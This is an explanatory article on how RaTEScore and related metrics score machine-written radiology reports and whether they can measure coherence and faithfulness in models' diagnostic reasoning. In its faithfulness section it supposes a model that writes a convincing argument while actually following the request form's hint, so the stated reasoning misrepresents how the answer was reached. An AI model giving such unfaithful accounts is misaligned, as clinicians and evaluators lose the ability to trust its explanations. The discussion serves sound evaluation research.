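# RaTEScore and related clinical text metrics as measures of logical coherence in medical reasoning by language models

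## Accuracy, factuality, coherence and faithfulness in medical text

RaTEScore is an automatic metric from 2024 that scores a machine-written radiology report by matching its medical terms against those in a radiologist's report on the same image. Researchers want such metrics because language models can write reports far faster than radiologists can check them. RaTEScore and most related metrics are reference-based, meaning they score a text only by comparing it with another text assumed to be correct.

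RaTEScore was designed to evaluate radiology reports and was not tested on the diagnostic reasoning that language models also write. It is therefore an open question whether it can tell a sound diagnostic argument from a muddled one. The answer depends on what "sound" means, and people who discuss medical AI often use the word for several different things without distinguishing them.

### Reports and reasoning traces

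A radiology report tells the doctor who ordered a scan what the scan shows. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, puts the patient's details and relevant history first, then a body that contains the findings, and then an impression.

The findings in a radiology report are mostly short statements of what the radiologist saw in the image, or looked for and did not see, such as "consolidation in the right lower lobe" (lung tissue full of fluid or pus where there should be air) or "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung). Reports are usually brief. Most of those in MIMIC-CXR, a research collection of chest X-rays with their reports, contain 50 to 200 words of free text, and some leave out whole sections, according to *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*.

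The impression is the conclusion of a radiology report. The American College of Radiology asks for a specific diagnosis where possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of candidate diseases) where appropriate, and any follow-up tests that would settle the diagnosis. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, adds that an impression should interpret the findings, not merely repeat them, and that it is the only part a busy clinician is sure to read. The radiologist therefore has to infer the impression from the findings, but the report rarely spells out that inference. The radiologist writes "consolidation" in the findings and "pneumonia" in the impression, and the reader supplies the link.

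A reasoning trace, the series of steps a model writes out before or alongside its diagnosis, is supposed to supply that link. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the material into the query, which is everything the model receives, the trace, and the answer. Some models write a trace because the user asks for one, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Others do so because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Scoring a trace step by step requires first cutting it into steps, and there is no natural place to cut. Lee and Hockenmaier mention sentence ends and blank lines as simple rules, but warn that the resulting steps can vary a good deal in size.

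### Four properties

Accuracy is the share of final answers or diagnostic labels that match the correct ones. A model that names the right disease in 80 cases out of 100 has an accuracy of 0.8. Accuracy measures only the reasoning outcome, which Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, define as the event of reaching a conclusion and distinguish from reasoning behaviour, the flow of logic that leads to it.

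Clinical factuality is how far the individual medical statements in a text agree with a reference text or with the patient's evidence. These two standards can conflict, as when a model correctly reports a small nodule that the radiologist overlooked and left out of the reference report. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, address what counts as a factual claim by distinguishing documented findings from clinical inferences and general medical knowledge. Under their rubric, a plausible but undocumented finding is an unsupported claim, while a suitably hedged inference that goes beyond the record is acceptable.

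A text is coherent if its statements do not contradict one another and its steps support the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish "validity", whether a step follows from the earlier ones or at least does not contradict them, from "coherence", whether the earlier steps supply what the new one needs. In their example, a step fails the coherence test because it adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. In what follows, "coherence" covers both properties.

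"Support" is a looser relation in medicine than in mathematics. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that diagnosis is mostly abductive, which means it works back from observations to the most plausible cause. Consolidation with a fever suggests pneumonia, but blood or a tumour can also fill part of a lung. Jiang and colleagues therefore require each step to be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, but not to strictly entail the next. As a result, nobody can check coherence in medicine by logic alone, without knowing what a finding is evidence for.

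Faithfulness means that the stated reasoning is what actually led the model to its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lee and Hockenmaier report that researchers more commonly use "faithful" to describe text that is consistent with its source or with its own earlier steps, but here it always has the causal meaning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple test from that meaning, which is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

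### One chest X-ray, four outputs

An invented case shows how a text can have some of these properties and lack others. A 70-year-old has had a fever and a cough for three days, and the referring doctor wrote "pneumonia?" on the request form. The reference report, the radiologist's text that serves as the standard, lists consolidation in the right lower lobe, air bronchograms (air-filled airways that show up against solid lung), a normal heart size and no pleural effusion. Its impression is pneumonia. Four models are given the chest X-ray and the form, and each writes a short trace.

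| Output | Text | Diagnosis | Clinical factuality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps | The lungs are clear. The right lower lobe is consolidated. Clear lungs with a fever indicate pneumonia. | Right | Mixed | Fails |
| False premises | The heart is enlarged. There is fluid around both lungs. Together these point to heart failure. | Wrong | Poor | Holds |
| Irrelevant truths | The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. The diagnosis is therefore pneumonia. | Right | Full | Fails |
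| Unused argument | The right lower lobe is consolidated, and the patient has a fever and a cough. Together these point to pneumonia. | Right | Full | Holds |

Scoring only the diagnosis gives full credit to a model that contradicts itself but reaches the right answer. Checking factuality catches part of the problem. If a model describes the lungs as both clear and consolidated, at least one of those statements must be false for that patient. But scoring each statement separately counts only the false claim and misses the contradiction between the two.

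In the heart-failure output, by contrast, the model misread the film but drew a reasonable inference from the findings it reported, since an enlarged heart with fluid on both sides is a standard picture of heart failure. A clinician who read only the text would have no reason to object.

True but irrelevant statements are a difficult case for reference-based metrics. Suppose an output concludes that a patient has pneumonia because the heart is normal and there is no fluid, and the reference report contains all three statements. The two findings are still no evidence for pneumonia, because they are just as consistent with a healthy person's X-ray.

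Suppose a model writes a flawless argument for pneumonia, but gives that answer whenever the request form suggests it, whatever the film shows. Even an expert could not detect this from the text alone. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that a written sequence may be a valid proof without being the computation the model performed. Finding the problem requires an experiment, such as substituting a normal film, keeping the same request form, and running the model again.

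A model that reaches the right answer by a route other than the one it describes can fail when that route is unreliable. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) illustrates this with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well on multiple-choice exams but fails with a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in the ECG. Similarly, a model that follows the doctor's note will fail when the note is wrong, and its explanation will look just as good.

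Faithfulness does not guarantee quality either. The self-contradicting trace might accurately record a muddled process, and Nwadike and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets. Faithfulness also cannot be inferred from the other scores. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) observe in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that an output may be complete and accurate even though its stated reasoning played no part in producing the answer.

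### Precision, recall and F1

Most metrics for clinical factuality begin by counting matches between a candidate report, the machine-written text under test, and a reference report. They match either whole statements or entities, which are medical terms together with their types, such as "pneumonia" with the type Disease. In the invented case, the reference report contains five items: right lower lobe consolidation, air bronchograms, normal heart size, no pleural effusion and pneumonia. Suppose the candidate report contains four: right lower lobe consolidation, normal heart size, no pleural effusion and a rib fracture. The first three match.

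Precision is the share of the candidate's items that match the reference, here 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference's items that the candidate contains, here 3/5 = 0.60. The invented fracture lowers precision, and the missing pneumonia and air bronchograms lower recall. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

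F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard to inflate by raising only one. A candidate containing only the word "pneumonia" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. The ordinary average would be 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

A metric that reports only precision cannot detect omissions. In their review, Jiang and colleagues make this criticism of the common procedure of splitting a text into small claims and verifying each one, because it does not check whether necessary claims are missing. Plain F1 is also limited because it gives every item equal weight, so omitting a pneumonia lowers the score as much as omitting a remark about heart size.

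### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Counting matches requires a rule for what matches. "Pneumonia" and "lung infection" share no words, and a metric that compares spelling would treat them as unrelated. Many metrics therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a trained model assigns to a word or a sentence so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

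cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the arrows' lengths, so that only direction affects the result, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In a made-up example with lists of two numbers, "pneumonia" is (0.8, 0.6), "lung infection" is (0.6, 0.8) and "rib fracture" is (0.6, −0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the bottom line is always 1. Pneumonia and lung infection get 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and pneumonia and rib fracture get 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

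Negation is the weak point of embedding-based metrics. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, note that sentences with opposite meanings may receive similar embeddings when they differ only by a negating word. Such pairs are common in radiology reports. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" appear in the same kinds of sentence but mean opposite things for the patient.

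### What a correlation with experts can show

Researchers usually test a metric by having experts score a set of texts, running the metric on the same texts and computing the correlation between the two sets of scores. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) lists three widely used coefficients: Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Each ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association of the kind it measures. For example, four reports might score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on a metric and receive 2, 5, 4 and 9 out of ten from a radiologist.

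Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two sets of scores, and the bars mark their averages. For the four reports, Pearson's coefficient is 0.92. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks. The metric ranks the reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and the radiologist ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, so ρ = 0.8. Kendall's τ compares the order of reports in each pair. The metric and the radiologist put five of the six possible pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The three coefficients describe the same data differently, so a Pearson figure from one study can't be compared with a Kendall figure from another. If the radiologist had given the best report 6 instead of 9, Pearson's coefficient would drop to 0.89 and the other two would stay the same.

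Ties complicate rank-based correlation coefficients. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that rating a hundred texts on a five-point scale must give at least twenty of them the same rating, and that statisticians still disagree about how well Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients handle ties.

A high correlation shows that the metric tends to rank the tested texts as these experts did on the question they answered. That may be enough for choosing between two report-writing systems, but it does not establish that the metric and the experts agree on any single report. A metric that always gave exactly half the expert's score would have a perfect correlation. Raw agreement can also be misleading. Two raters who each approve nine reports in ten at random will agree 82% of the time by chance, which is why Jiang and colleagues want judges checked with statistics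 that subtract chance agreement. Evidence that a metric tracks expert opinion on chest X-ray reports does not show that it would do so on diagnostic arguments.

The larger difficulty is whether the metric measures coherence at all. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) borrow from educational testing the distinction between reliability, whether a measure gives stable results, and validity, whether it measures what its users think it measures. If the coherent traces in a collection also happen to contain the fewest factual errors, a metric that only counts factual errors will correlate with experts' ratings of coherence, perhaps strongly, without measuring coherence. Separating the two requires texts like the irrelevant truths above, where the facts are correct but the argument is incoherent.

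Expert ratings cannot serve as the standard for faithfulness. A radiologist who reads a good argument will score it as good even if the model did not use it to reach its answer, and a metric that agreed perfectly with the radiologist would be wrong in the same way.

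## How RaTEScore is computed

Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced the metric in *RaTEScore*, which they presented in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The name is short for "Radiological Report (Text) Evaluation". The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wanted to correct three faults in the metrics then in use.

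Metrics that counted shared words missed synonyms. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on models that interpret radiology images, gives the example of "heart enlargement" and "cardiomegaly". These metrics also gave overly high scores to opposites such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". RadGraph F1 already compared medical entities, but it relied on a model trained only on chest X-ray reports. CheXbert, another common tool, could label only 14 chest abnormalities.

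LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, agreed better with human readers. But Zhao and colleagues considered them too expensive for large evaluations, hard to explain and possibly biased. They wanted a metric that was cheap to run and had intermediate results a person could inspect.

RaTEScore compares a candidate report with a reference report, without using the image, and returns one number, normally between 0 and 1. A tagger, a small language model that labels words, extracts the entities from each report, and an encoder converts each entity's name into an embedding. For every entity in one report, the software finds the most similar name in the other, then does the same in reverse. The score is a weighted average of those similarities.

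### Extracting the entities

The tagger turns each report into a list of entities. Each entity is a pair (n, t), where n is the name and t is one of five types. All but the last of the examples below come from the invented pneumonia case.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Parts of the body | "right lower lobe" |
| Abnormality | Visible features such as masses, effusion and oedema | "consolidation" |
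| Disease | Higher-level diagnostic conclusions | "pneumonia" |
| Non-Abnormality | An abnormality that the text rules out | "pleural effusion" in "no pleural effusion" |
| Non-Disease | A disease that the text rules out | "pneumonia" in "no evidence of pneumonia" |

The Abnormality and Disease types roughly correspond to the findings and impression sections of a report. Because embeddings handle negation poorly, RaTEScore leaves the denial out of an entity's name and records it with the two "Non-" types.

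Zhao and colleagues made the tagger by further training DeBERTa v3, a general-purpose language model, on radiology sentences. It labels every token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. "B" marks the first token of an entity, "I" marks each later token in it, and "O" marks tokens outside any entity. In "No pleural effusion", the correct labels are O for "No", B-Non-Abnormality for "pleural" and I-Non-Abnormality for "effusion". Each of the five entity types has a B label and an I label, so there are eleven labels including O.

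Negation usually appears within a sentence, and the documentation page for the tagger, *RaTE-NER-Deberta*, recommends running it one sentence at a time. The page's example code cuts off input after 512 tokens, so a long report processed whole could lose its ending, where the impression often appears. The documented method splits text into sentences at a full stop followed by a space. One public implementation of the metric instead uses medspaCy, a toolkit for clinical text, and discards fragments of fewer than three characters. The two methods will sometimes split the same report differently, for example after "Dr.", and the tagger may then return different entities.

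The scoring step pools the entities from all of a report's sentences into one list. In the invented example, "right lower lobe" and "consolidation" become separate items, and the list does not record that the consolidation is in that lobe.

### RaTE-NER and the tagger's own score

Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called RaTE-NER to train the tagger. NER stands for named-entity recognition, the task of finding terms in a text and sorting them into types. Annotators hand-labelled 13,235 sentences from 1,816 reports in the hospital database MIMIC-IV. The sentences cover 22 body regions and nine imaging methods, including X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound.

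Hospital reports mostly describe common diseases, so the team added 37,134 sentences from Radiopaedia, an online collection of radiology cases. They labelled 3,529 of these by hand for testing and the other 33,605 with a largely automatic procedure. First, GPT-4 received a few hand-labelled examples and extracted organs, abnormal descriptions and diseases. The team then compared each extracted term with a library assembled from standard medical vocabularies and discarded terms whose cosine similarity to the library fell below 0.83. They also removed sentences in which the remaining labels were too sparse. Finally, they searched for words such as "no", "without", "unremarkable" and "intact" to decide which terms a sentence ruled out.

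About 78% of the entities in the training set come from Radiopaedia, but only 8% of those are labelled Non-Abnormality or Non-Disease, the two labels for negation, compared with 32% of the entities from MIMIC-IV. This is presumably because people publish cases for what they show, whereas radiologists writing hospital reports also list what they looked for and did not find. The hand-labelled MIMIC-IV part therefore supplies more than half of the examples of negation, although it is much smaller.

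On the test sentences, the tagger reached a precision of 0.567, a recall of 0.575 and an F1 of 0.571, so it did not correctly identify more than four in ten of the entities that the annotators had marked. This is a modest result, and the rest of the metric depends on the tagger. The scores may understate how well it works, because such taggers are usually scored on matching the exact words as well as the type. Under that rule, a tagger that returns "effusion" where the annotator marked "pleural effusion" gets no credit, although the shorter name would work nearly as well in the later steps.

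Zhao and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.754 for the tagger. They do not define accuracy, but in this kind of task it normally means the share of tokens labeled correctly, including tokens outside any entity. The figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also tried taggers that evaluate whole phrases instead of labelling tokens one by one. The best of these had a higher F1 (0.610) but a lower accuracy (0.730) than the token-by-token DeBERTa version, which the team chose for the published scores. The automatic labels helped. Training on the MIMIC-IV and Radiopaedia sentences together gave an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.531 for MIMIC-IV alone and 0.541 for Radiopaedia alone.

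### Matching names with BioLORD

The encoder is a ready-made model called BioLORD-2023-C, trained to give similar embeddings to different names for the same medical concept. *BioLORD-2023* (2023) describes two sources of training material: knowledge graphs, which are databases of how medical concepts relate to one another, and definitions that a language model wrote for 400,000 concepts.

Zhao and colleagues compared five encoders by how well the resulting metric correlated with radiologists' ratings of single sentences. BioLORD had the highest Pearson correlation, at 0.540. Two models trained on radiology text scored lower, RadBERT at 0.519 and CXR-BERT at 0.368. They attribute BioLORD's lead to its training goal, which is close to what the metric needs. Training on radiology reports seems to matter less here than recognizing that terms such as "lung" and "pulmonary" are related.

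The encoder receives only the entity's name, not the surrounding sentence, so "pleural effusion" has the same embedding in "large pleural effusion" as in "no pleural effusion". Only the entity type distinguishes the two mentions.

Let x be the reference report and x̂ the candidate report. Let fᵢ be the embedding of the i-th entity in the reference and f̂ⱼ that of the j-th entity in the candidate. The best match for candidate entity j is the reference entity i* with the highest cosine similarity:

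i* = arg maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, f̂ⱼ)

The formula selects matches without using entity types, so an effusion reported as absent can be the best match for one reported as present. Two entities in the candidate can also match the same entity in the reference. Because there is no minimum similarity, every entity is matched, even when the other report contains nothing like it.

### The penalty, the weights and the final score

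Once the software has a pair, it compares the types. If they agree, the similarity of the pair is the cosine of the two names. If they differ, the formula multiplies the cosine by a penalty factor p, which in the paper's worked example is about 0.36:

sim(eᵢ, êⱼ) = cos(fᵢ, f̂ⱼ) if the types are the same

sim(eᵢ, êⱼ) = p × cos(fᵢ, f̂ⱼ) if the types differ

Here eᵢ and êⱼ are the two entities, each consisting of a name and a type. If the reference rules out a pleural effusion and the candidate reports one, the names are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the type mismatch reduces the credit to 0.36.

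The next step averages the similarities over all entities in the candidate, with a weight for each pair:

S(x, x̂) = Σⱼ W(tᵢ*, t̂ⱼ) × sim(eᵢ*, êⱼ) / Σⱼ W(tᵢ*, t̂ⱼ)

W is a five-by-five table with one weight for each combination of types. Zhao and colleagues included it because some matches matter more than others, whereas plain F1 counts them all equally. Readers of a radiology report assume that a body part is normal unless told otherwise, so a match between two abnormalities should count for more than a match between two normal findings.

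Since W appears in both the numerator and the denominator, only the ratios between weights matter. The weights depend only on the entity types. A tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung under pressure, which can kill within minutes) and a small harmless scar would both be Abnormality, so the formula cannot give the pneumothorax more weight for being more dangerous.

S(x, x̂) starts from the candidate's entities and looks for support in the reference, so it plays the role of precision. Exchanging the two reports gives S(x̂, x), which starts from the reference's entities and plays the role of recall. RaTEScore is their harmonic mean, as in F1:

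RaTEScore = 2 × S(x, x̂) × S(x̂, x) / [S(x, x̂) + S(x̂, x)]

If the two directional scores add up to 0, the formula sets the result to 0.

RaTEScore only partly resembles F1, because it still gives some credit for a missing finding. Suppose the reference contains a consolidation and a pleural effusion, both of type Abnormality, and the candidate mentions only the consolidation. Precision is 1 under either metric. In plain F1, recall is 1/2 and the final score is 0.67. RaTEScore instead matches the effusion to the candidate's only entity, the consolidation. If the cosine similarity between those two names were 0.4 (an invented figure) and all weights were equal, recall would be (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 and the final score would be 0.82, even though the candidate omits half of the findings.

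### Fitting p and W to radiologists' ratings

Zhao and colleagues used an automated search to find values for p and the 25 entries of W that brought the metric's scores into line with radiologists' ratings. The search method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, tries one set of values, records how well it performs, and then tries new values that resemble the better ones so far.

The ratings came from RaTE-Eval, a benchmark built by the same team, in which radiologists judged pairs of reports. It has 2,215 pairs of single sentences and 1,856 pairs of longer passages. The team used 80% of each set, roughly 1,770 sentence pairs and 1,480 passage pairs, in the search to fit 26 numbers, and kept the rest for testing. That is a reasonable amount of data overall, but some combinations of types must be rare, such as a Disease whose nearest name is an Anatomy term. The corresponding entries of W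 are probably based on few examples.

The weights therefore have more than one version. When Zhao and colleagues tested RaTEScore on ReXVal, an older collection of rated chest X-ray reports, they used a matrix they had tuned on the longer passages, because most ReXVal reports are long. In one public implementation, p is an entry in the same table as W, so a user who changes the matrix may also change the penalty for negation. Readers cannot tell from a RaTEScore figure alone which matrix produced it.

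The fitting also affects what a score means. Zhao and colleagues say only that the search aimed for alignment with human scoring, and they report mainly correlations, which do not test whether the scores themselves are right. So a RaTEScore of 0.65 does not mean that 65% of a report is right. Similarly, the fitted value of p is the one that, together with the other 25 values, worked best on those pairs, not a medical judgement that a reversed finding deserves about a third of the credit.

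### Where the software differs from the formula

The printed formula applies the penalty whenever the two types differ, which covers 20 ordered combinations. The public implementation that stores p with the weights applies it to only eight of them, those in which one report asserts an abnormality or a disease and the other rules one out. An Abnormality matched with a Disease keeps its full similarity, as does Anatomy matched with any type.

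The narrower rule may be what Zhao and colleagues had in mind. They call p a "negative penalty factor" in their implementation notes, and their examples of a mismatch all involve negation. *RadSight* also describes the metric as matching "with negation penalties". The two rules can still score an individual pair very differently. Lymphadenopathy, meaning enlarged lymph nodes, is one of the paper's examples of a Disease, but a tagger could easily label it as an Abnormality in some sentences. If the label differed between the two reports, a perfect match of names would score 0.36 under the printed formula and 1 in the software. The narrower rule seems better, because the boundary between a finding and a diagnosis is vaguer than the one between present and absent.

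Ties are a smaller problem that affects both versions. If a report describes a pleural effusion on the right and none on the left, the tagger may extract "pleural effusion" twice, once as Abnormality and once as Non-Abnormality. The two names would have identical embeddings and match any mention of an effusion equally well. The formula has no rule for breaking the tie, and the software selects a match by name similarity, regardless of type. If it selects the same entity each time, a candidate identical to the reference will not get a perfect score. One of its two entities would get 1 and the other 0.36, for a score of 0.68 with equal weights.

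According to its package page, RaTEScore uses the DeBERTa tagger and BioLORD-2023-C by default, but users can replace BioLORD with another encoder. Other packages also include the metric. One is *RadEval* (2025), a toolkit by Xu, Zhang and colleagues for evaluating radiology text, whose developers refined and standardised the implementations they collected. RaTEScore figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the same software, encoder and weights produced them.

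### What tagging errors do to the score

Every later step uses the tagger's output without checking it, so a tagging mistake can raise the score as well as lower it. In the invented case, if the tagger overlooks the "rib fracture" that one candidate adds, the addition does not lower that candidate's score. If the tagger overlooks "pneumonia" in the reference, a candidate that omits the diagnosis is not penalized for the omission. A candidate that includes it may even score lower, because its "pneumonia" is then matched to a less similar term, such as "consolidation".

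The tagger's errors in entity type matter most when they involve negation. If both reports rule out an effusion in different words and the tagger mislabels one of them, a correct match of identical names earns 0.36 instead of 1. The reverse error is more worrying. If the reference rules out an effusion, the candidate reports one, and the tagger labels both as Non-Abnormality, the candidate gets full credit for a contradiction. Zhao and colleagues give the tagger's performance only for all types together, so we can't tell from their figures how often this confusion occurs.

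Errors in where an entity starts or ends lower the score less. "Effusion" and "pleural effusion" have similar embeddings, so the pair loses only a little credit. This is an advantage of comparing embeddings over requiring identical strings.

When two reports contain the same sentence, the tagger makes the same mistakes in both, so the entities still match. If a candidate words the finding differently, the tagger might get one wording right and the other wrong, and the entities may not match. The encoder was meant to stop the metric from favouring candidates that copy the radiologist's phrasing, but the tagger may bring back some of that bias.

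Many of the tagger's errors will average out when two report-writing systems are compared over thousands of reports, provided that the tagger handles both systems' style equally well. But in a single short report with three or four entities, one wrong label can determine the score.

### The Foley catheter example

Zhao and colleagues work through an example in their appendix where the reference is "A Foley catheter is in situ" and the candidate is "A Foley catheter is not in place". The two sentences contradict each other about whether the catheter, a tube that drains urine from the bladder, is in place.

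The tagger extracts two entities from each text. The reference yields ("Foley catheter", Anatomy) and ("in situ", Non-Abnormality), and the candidate yields ("Foley catheter", Anatomy) and ("not in place", Abnormality). The tagger labels the catheter as Anatomy although it is not a body part; none of the five entity types covers medical devices.

"Foley catheter" matches "Foley catheter" with a cosine of 1. "Not in place" matches "in situ" with a cosine of 0.83. In this instance the tagger has left the word "not" inside the name, and the encoder still rates the two opposite phrases as very similar. Their types differ, so the penalty applies. The text of the appendix gives p as 0.37, but the calculation uses 0.36. The weight is 0.91 for the pair of catheters and 0.94 for the other pair:

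S(x, x̂) = (0.91 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.36) / (0.91 + 0.94) ≈ 0.644

In the other direction, the order of the types changes and the weight of the mismatched pair falls from 0.94 to 0.83. That this equals the cosine is a coincidence:

S(x̂, x) = (0.91 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.36) / (0.91 + 0.83) ≈ 0.666

The paper prints a final score of 0.676. That figure cannot be right, because a harmonic mean always lies between the two numbers that go into it, and 0.676 is higher than both. The correct result is

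2 × 0.644 × 0.666 / (0.644 + 0.666) ≈ 0.655

Using 0.37 for p would raise the result only to about 0.66, so it does not explain the discrepancy. The error is small and does not affect the paper's other results.

The size of the score matters more than the slip. Two contradictory sentences score about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Without the penalty (p = 1), they would score about 0.92. Even with no credit for the contradictory entity pair (p = 0), they would still score about 0.51, because both sentences mention a Foley catheter and that match carries about half of the weight. No value of p can fix this, because the metric averages over entities and one of the two matches perfectly.

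*RadSEM* (2026), which presents a later metric for radiology reports, describes RaTEScore as "sensitive to negations". This is fair if it means that reversing a finding lowers the score, but the score will not necessarily be low. An unrelated candidate whose entities had the right types but a cosine similarity of only 0.4 with their nearest matches would score 0.4, well below the sentence that contradicts the reference. That order makes some sense for a measure of text similarity, but the contradictory sentence is more harmful for a nurse who needs to know whether the patient has a catheter.

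The drop also shrinks as reports get longer. In a report with ten equally weighted entities, reversing only one finding lowers the score from 1 to about 0.94. The candidate report gets this near-perfect score even if the reversed finding is the pneumonia, the main point of the report.

Zhao and colleagues tested how often RaTEScore ranks reports in the wrong order, using 847 reports that a language model had rewritten. The version with the same meaning scored higher than the version with the opposite meaning 67% of the time.

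### The authors' stated limits

Zhao and colleagues list two limitations. First, they did not train the encoder further for comparing reports, which they suggest as a future improvement. The Foley example supports this suggestion, since the cosine similarity between "in situ" and "not in place" is 0.83. Second, they tested the metric only on radiology reports, not on other medical texts or on other tasks such as medical question answering and summarisation.

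*HARE* (2025) later applied the same combination of entity recognition and embedding similarity to histopathology reports, which describe tissue under a microscope. It is a separate metric because the terms that matter in these reports differ from those in radiology reports. *RadEval* lists RaTEScore as a metric for chest X-rays, although RaTEScore was designed to cover nine imaging methods and the whole body.

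Question answering is the more important gap for diagnostic reasoning, because models often write reasoning traces in response to medical questions. These traces also contain kinds of sentence that are rare in reports, such as "if this were heart failure, the heart would be enlarged". None of the tagger's five types is for a disease the writer is only considering.

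## How other metrics measure clinical factuality, and why that is not accuracy

RaTEScore compares medical entities, while other metrics compare words, diagnostic labels, sentences or lists of errors. The choice of unit largely determines which mistakes a metric can detect.

### Shared words and token embeddings

BLEU came from machine translation and ROUGE from text summarisation. Both count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the candidate shares with the reference. BLEU measures n-gram precision and applies a "brevity penalty" to candidates shorter than the reference. ROUGE puts more weight on recall. According to *RadEval*, both remain popular baselines because they need no medical model or annotation.

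BLEU-2 measures how many of a candidate's single words and neighbouring word pairs also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "No pleural effusion is seen" and the candidate is "Pleural effusion is seen". All the candidate's words and word pairs occur in the reference, so both precisions are 1. The penalty for having four words instead of five is e^(1 − 5/4) ≈ 0.78, so the candidate scores 0.78 even though it contradicts the reference. "The pleural spaces are clear" means nearly the same as the reference, but shares only the word "pleural" with it. Because they have no word pair in common, its BLEU-2 is 0 unless the software corrects for zero counts.

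BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence, and BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. It then averages the similarities in both directions, much as RaTEScore does with entities. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could score high on BERTScore even if their BLEU is low. The review also warns that BERTScore is "agnostic to factual accuracy" and may reward plausible but false statements.

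### Fourteen labels

CheXbert F1 compares the labels that a classifier, CheXbert, assigns to two reports, and doesn't compare their wording directly. CheXbert reads a chest X-ray report and assigns a status to each of 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "no finding". The metric computes F1 from the two resulting sets of labels. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained the classifier first on the output of an older rule-based program, then on a small set of expert annotations enlarged by backtranslation, which rewords text by translating it into another language and back.

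Several different F1 scores go by this name. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* distinguishes F1-14, which uses all the labels, from F1-5, which uses only atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Researchers may also pool the counts from all reports or compute an F1 for each report and average them. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) does both, and counts an uncertain finding, such as "possible pneumonia", as positive in the pooled scores but not in the per-report average.

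### Entities and relations

RadGraph F1 keeps more of the report's structure. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) defined a scheme for turning a report into a graph of entities joined by labelled links. Each entity is either a piece of anatomy or an observation, and each observation is marked as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. "Located At" links an observation to a body part, and "Modify" links a word such as "right" to the word it qualifies. The third type of link, "Suggestive Of", shows that the presence of one observation is inferred from another, as pneumonia is from consolidation. Only 431 of the 9,251 links in the training reports are of this type.

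Jain and colleagues trained an extraction model to build the graphs automatically. It reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on reports from the hospital that supplied its training data, and 0.91 and 0.73 on reports from a second hospital.

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how RadGraph F1 compares two graphs. The metric averages two F1 scores, one for entities with the same text and type and one for relations with the same ends and label. Suppose the reference has "pneumothorax in the right lung" and the candidate has "pneumothorax in the left lung". Two of the three entities in each match, so the entity F1 is 0.67. Each also has two relations. The link from pneumothorax to lung matches, but the link from "right" or "left" to lung does not, so the relation F1 is 0.5. The average is 0.58. Unlike RaTEScore, RadGraph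 F1 records the location, but it still gives more than half the maximum score to a candidate that puts the collapsed lung on the wrong side. Other versions of the metric use different rules for what counts as a correct match, as *RadEval* notes, and would give a different score.

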